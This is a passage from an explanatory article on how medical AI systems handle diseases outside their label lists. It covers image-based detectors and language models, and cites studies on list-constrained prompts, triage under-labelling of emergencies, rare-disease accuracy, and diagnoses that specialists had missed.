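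In medicine, the gap may not exist. The X-rays of two healthy people with different builds may differ more than one person's X-rays with and without a crescent of gas. The gap also has to exist in the features the detector uses. If the network has no feature that responds to the gas, as the familiarity hypothesis suggests may happen, that person's two X-rays will have almost identical features.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail on a particular disease. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing methods may work because real data have helpful properties that the worst cases lack. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style, but developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The microscope tests in *OpenMIBOOD* fit this conclusion, since the best detector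 recognised a new stain perfectly but did poorly when only the type of cancer changed.

### What developers can still do

Developers can control false alarms much more reliably than misses. They have plenty of familiar cases, so they can set a threshold that flags about 5% of them and expect a similar rate in similar patients. The detection rate, however, depends on diseases they have not seen. They can measure it for diseases they deliberately withhold, as the Google team did, but a reported detection rate of 80% for "unlisted disease" applies only to the diseases in the test.

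Detectors are best suited to obvious mismatches, such as a child's X-ray in a system for adults or an image from an unfamiliar scanner. They are less reliable at catching an unlisted disease that changes only a small part of an otherwise normal image. If developers know of such a disease and it is dangerous, they should collect examples and add a label for it. The commercial chest X-ray product in the Dutch study already has a label for free gas under the diaphragm. Unlike a warning that the image is unfamiliar, a specific label also shows the doctor what to do next.

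For everything else, the software can at least describe its result accurately. For the woman with the perforated bowel, "None of the four target findings detected" would be true, unlike "No finding". When the software does abstain, someone has to examine the patient as if it had never run. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study left about as much disease untreated when the model abstained as when it was wrong, so a hospital cannot assume that a blank result will make a doctor examine the patient more carefully.

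## Do general-purpose language models have the same problem?

Adding labels one disease at a time will never cover everything a patient might have. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has no list of diseases. It is trained on huge amounts of text and generates its answer in pieces of words. It uses softmax to choose each piece, but the pieces can spell the name of any disease. If the woman with the perforated bowel typed in her symptoms, the answer could name a perforation or include a question about whether the pain began suddenly. It could also include a warning that the diagnosis is uncertain and advice to have a doctor examine her that day.

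A general-purpose model can still fall back on a default label. The developer of a medical app may instruct it to choose from a fixed list, or the answer may have to fit a form or billing code that accepts only one label. Even without these constraints, the model may be biased toward common or mild explanations, perhaps because they appear more often in its training data.

### When the prompt contains a list

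Sometimes developers use a language model purely as a classifier. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, first posted in September 2025, tested what this does to patients whose condition is not on the list. One of their datasets had six labels: arthritis, asthma, jaundice, drug reaction, dengue and cervical spondylitis (wear in the neck). They gave four models descriptions of other complaints, such as migraine and stomach trouble, and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the six labels. Their measure was entropy:

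entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*₆ log₂ *p*₆)

Entropy is 0 bits if one label gets all the probability and 2.58 bits if all six get equal shares. For a patient who fits none of the labels, it should be close to 2.58. The entropy was 1.0 to 2.1 bits when calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to the options, and 0.7 to 1.2 bits when calculated from the confidence the models stated when asked. A model that gives one label 84% and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 1.0 bit, and at 90% the entropy is 0.7 bits.

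The researchers' own method reached about 2.5 bits. The model invents patient descriptions for each of the six diseases, and the software checks which resemble the real description. A migraine presumably doesn't resemble any one of the six much more than the others, so the probabilities stay nearly even.

An even spread can also come from a listed disease, as the split votes on the heart scans can. The entropy figures don't show how many unlisted cases a cut-off would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The models had 7 to 8 billion adjustable settings, far fewer than the largest models have. Even so, any of them could probably have written "migraine" if the prompt had allowed it, which means much of this problem came from the list.

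Larger models choose well from a list that contains the right answer. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, gave models 207 radiology cases, each with a list of possible diagnoses. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 91.8% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 89.4%. These scores don't show what the models would do if the right diagnosis were missing. Across all models tested, 87.2% of errors were clinically plausible alternatives, which a doctor may find harder to reject than an implausible one.

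Some systems for rare diseases also combine a language model with a list of diseases. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the best-known of these, DeepRare, ranks diseases from a set of 3,134, while doctors have identified more than 10,000 rare ones. A prompt in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) requires five diseases from OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, for every patient, along with a confidence rating of high, moderate or low. A patient whose disease is missing from the catalogue would still get five names, and a "low" rating might be the only sign that all five were wrong.

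### "None of the other answers"

Developers could add an option for patients who fit nothing on the list. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would use one. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam collection and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer for 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of these in March and April 2025.

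All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three lost between 18 and 25 answers each. The models often picked an option that the clinician had judged wrong even though the correct one was available. The skin classifiers did the same in 2019 when they ignored "None of the others".

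The experiment shows that a model won't necessarily use an "other" option on a form when it should. It can't show how often real patients would get a wrong diagnosis, because exam writers choose wrong options to be tempting and patients don't arrive with a set of options. Some of the questions weren't about diagnosis. In the published example, the original answer was "Reassurance". The researchers also didn't give the altered questions to doctors, who might have lost marks too. And since "none" was always right, a model that chose it every time without reading the question would have scored 100%.

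The two models designed to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest answers. Many newer models also reason this way, so they may lose fewer answers too, but these results cannot confirm it.

### How an answer form changes the advice

People often ask a chatbot about symptoms before they decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information gave this as a major reason for doing so. For them, the most important label is the triage level, or how urgently they need care. A level that is too low can delay treatment even if the model names the right disease.

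OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, made it choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Their cases included two clear emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each described with and without test results. Varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms produced 64 answers to these emergencies. In 33 of those answers, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

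Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In its explanations, the model identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as a warning sign, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such error in 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The diagnosis alone makes each of these an emergency, whereas the danger of an asthma attack depends on how it develops.

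Irrelevant normal results could also stop a warning from appearing. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 answers when the description included only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results, even though normal blood tests don't rule out a risk of suicide.

The form influenced these results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the basic versions of the same cases through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original form, 8 of 48 emergency answers were too mild, all of them for the asthma attack without test results. The researchers then rewrote the cases in a patient's own words. Half of the ratings were too mild when the models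 could answer freely, compared with 10 of 48 when they had to answer with a single letter.

Free text often made the advice conditional, not simply worse. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones (acids in the blood) immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The raters usually scored this as "within 24–48 hours". About 60% of all the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A form that accepts only one letter cannot record such a plan, and neither can a billing code.

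In another experiment by the same team, the answer format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free-text answers, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. A hospital therefore needs to test a model in the format its staff or patients will use. It should also check the reference answers, because a clinician who reviewed the asthma case was not convinced that the patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

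### Do newer models still call emergencies mild?

Three other studies cover different specialties, and two of them cover newer models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used psychiatric cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used conditions such as a twisted testicle or a blocked, infected kidney.

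| Study | Models | Emergencies given a less urgent label |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 | 33 of 64 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original form | Six models, including GPT-5.4 | 8 of 48 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots, March 2026 | 23 of 415 |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, July 2026 | 4, 8 and 11 of 50 |
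| Cai and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026 | 6 of 450 |

The table does not show a steady improvement over time, because the cases differ between rows. Even the first two rows can't be compared fairly, because ChatGPT Health made only one error on the four basic cases that the second study used.

Still, the August results are good. GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX and a Chinese health assistant called AQ sent the patient to the emergency department in all 75 of their emergency answers. Kimi 3.0 missed one and Claude Opus 4.8 missed five. Each model also kept at least 96% of the non-emergencies out of the emergency department, so the models were not simply sending everyone there. But 28 of all 900 answers (3.1%) contained an error that the urologists considered dangerous, such as unsafe advice on self-treatment.

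Lung and breathing problems seem harder for these models. In July, ChatGPT-5.5 labeled 8% of these emergencies too mildly, and Grok 4.1 did so for 22%. Asthma cases also accounted for most of ChatGPT Health's errors, so this may be a lasting weakness, although the two studies used different cases and standards.

The psychiatric results are evidence against a general preference for mild labels. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The other 23 were missed emergencies, and these were closer to a classifier's "No finding" errors. The chatbots often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly, but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because there was no suicidal intent, violence or other well-known danger sign. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases, as they did in nearly all their answers, so the ratings were useless as a warning of these errors.

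Newer versions were not always safer. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same families, the share of emergencies recognised rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4.2 for Grok, did not change for GPT-5, and fell by 3.6 for Gemini Pro.

Real records are messier than these written cases, which all supplied the relevant facts. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 emergency patients. Cai and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 62% for the best model, but that figure does not separate labels that were too mild from those that were too urgent.

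Models may also settle on a diagnosis too early. 2 Minute Medicine (2026) summarises a study in which language models had to list the possible diagnoses early in a case and consistently narrowed the list to a single answer too soon.

### Rare diseases, and comparisons with narrow programs

Language models do worse on rare diseases than on common ones, as we would expect if they favour familiar explanations. *MeDxAgent* (2026) tested a model that questioned a simulated patient, and it was right in 56.3% of common-disease cases and 37.1% of rare-disease cases. Dividing the work among several cooperating copies of a model raised these figures to 61.1% and 49.0%. The gap narrowed from 19 points to 12, so part of the weakness on rare diseases came from how the system gathered and organised the facts.

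*MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model with a narrow program on the same cases. The narrow program, a descendant of the Leeds approach, calculates probabilities for 49 diseases with Bayes' theorem and uses a language model only for the conversation. It performed nearly the same on common and rare diseases, while the language model alone did much worse on the rare ones. It also declined to answer more often on rare cases. The researchers' explanation is that the narrow program's symptom tables don't depend on how common a disease is, whereas a language model favours diseases that appear often in medical text.

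A larger comparison, by Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), also favoured the specialised program. It used 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Exomiser, an older program that matches a patient's features to catalogued diseases, ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases. The best language model, o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. That model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The input was also a list of standard medical terms, the format Exomiser was built for.

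Both comparisons left out the patients who matter most here, those whose disease the narrow program doesn't cover. Everyone in the first had one of the program's 49 diseases, and everyone in the second had a disease from the kind of catalogue that Exomiser searches. A patient with a disease outside the 49 could at best get no answer from the first program, while a language model would have some chance of naming it. A fair test would include such patients and count how many got a reassuring label from each program.

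The drop in accuracy on rare diseases is also only indirect evidence of a default, because the overall scores don't show whether a wrong answer was a harmless common illness, a dangerous common one or another rare disease. The effect of rarity is hard to isolate, too. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), small language models were right in 0.7% to 4.6% of cases of extremely rare disease, compared with about 24% for a tool that looks diseases up. But the more common diseases in the paper's data were also more famous, so the study could not separate the effect of prevalence from that of fame.

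### Diagnoses that doctors had missed

Language models have also found diseases that specialists overlooked. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave the o3 Deep Research model the clinical and genetic records of 376 patients whom experts had failed to diagnose. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that the model's leads resulted in diagnoses for 18 of them (4.8%). According to TechInformed, the model proposed explanations with evidence, which specialists then checked.

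Before that, the team tested the model on 20 solved cases. According to JMIR, it got 19 right, and in the twentieth it flagged a second diagnosis that the clinicians had missed.

Any fresh review might have found some of the 18 diagnoses, because researchers keep discovering new links between genes and diseases. But specialists had already analyzed these cases, so even a small yield is valuable. The other 358 patients still had no diagnosis.

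Results from ordinary clinics are more mixed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 answers that a language model gave to clinicians in African primary care. In one case, the clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman only with a runny nose, and the model also identified anaemia from her blood count. Reviewers found major gaps or misleading information in 24 answers (1.6%), including inappropriate reassurance about an abnormal blood count. In another of the 24, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Her symptoms could have meant an ectopic pregnancy, the disease that was hidden when a Navy corpsman used the general list. The model omitted this possibility even though it was not restricted to a list.
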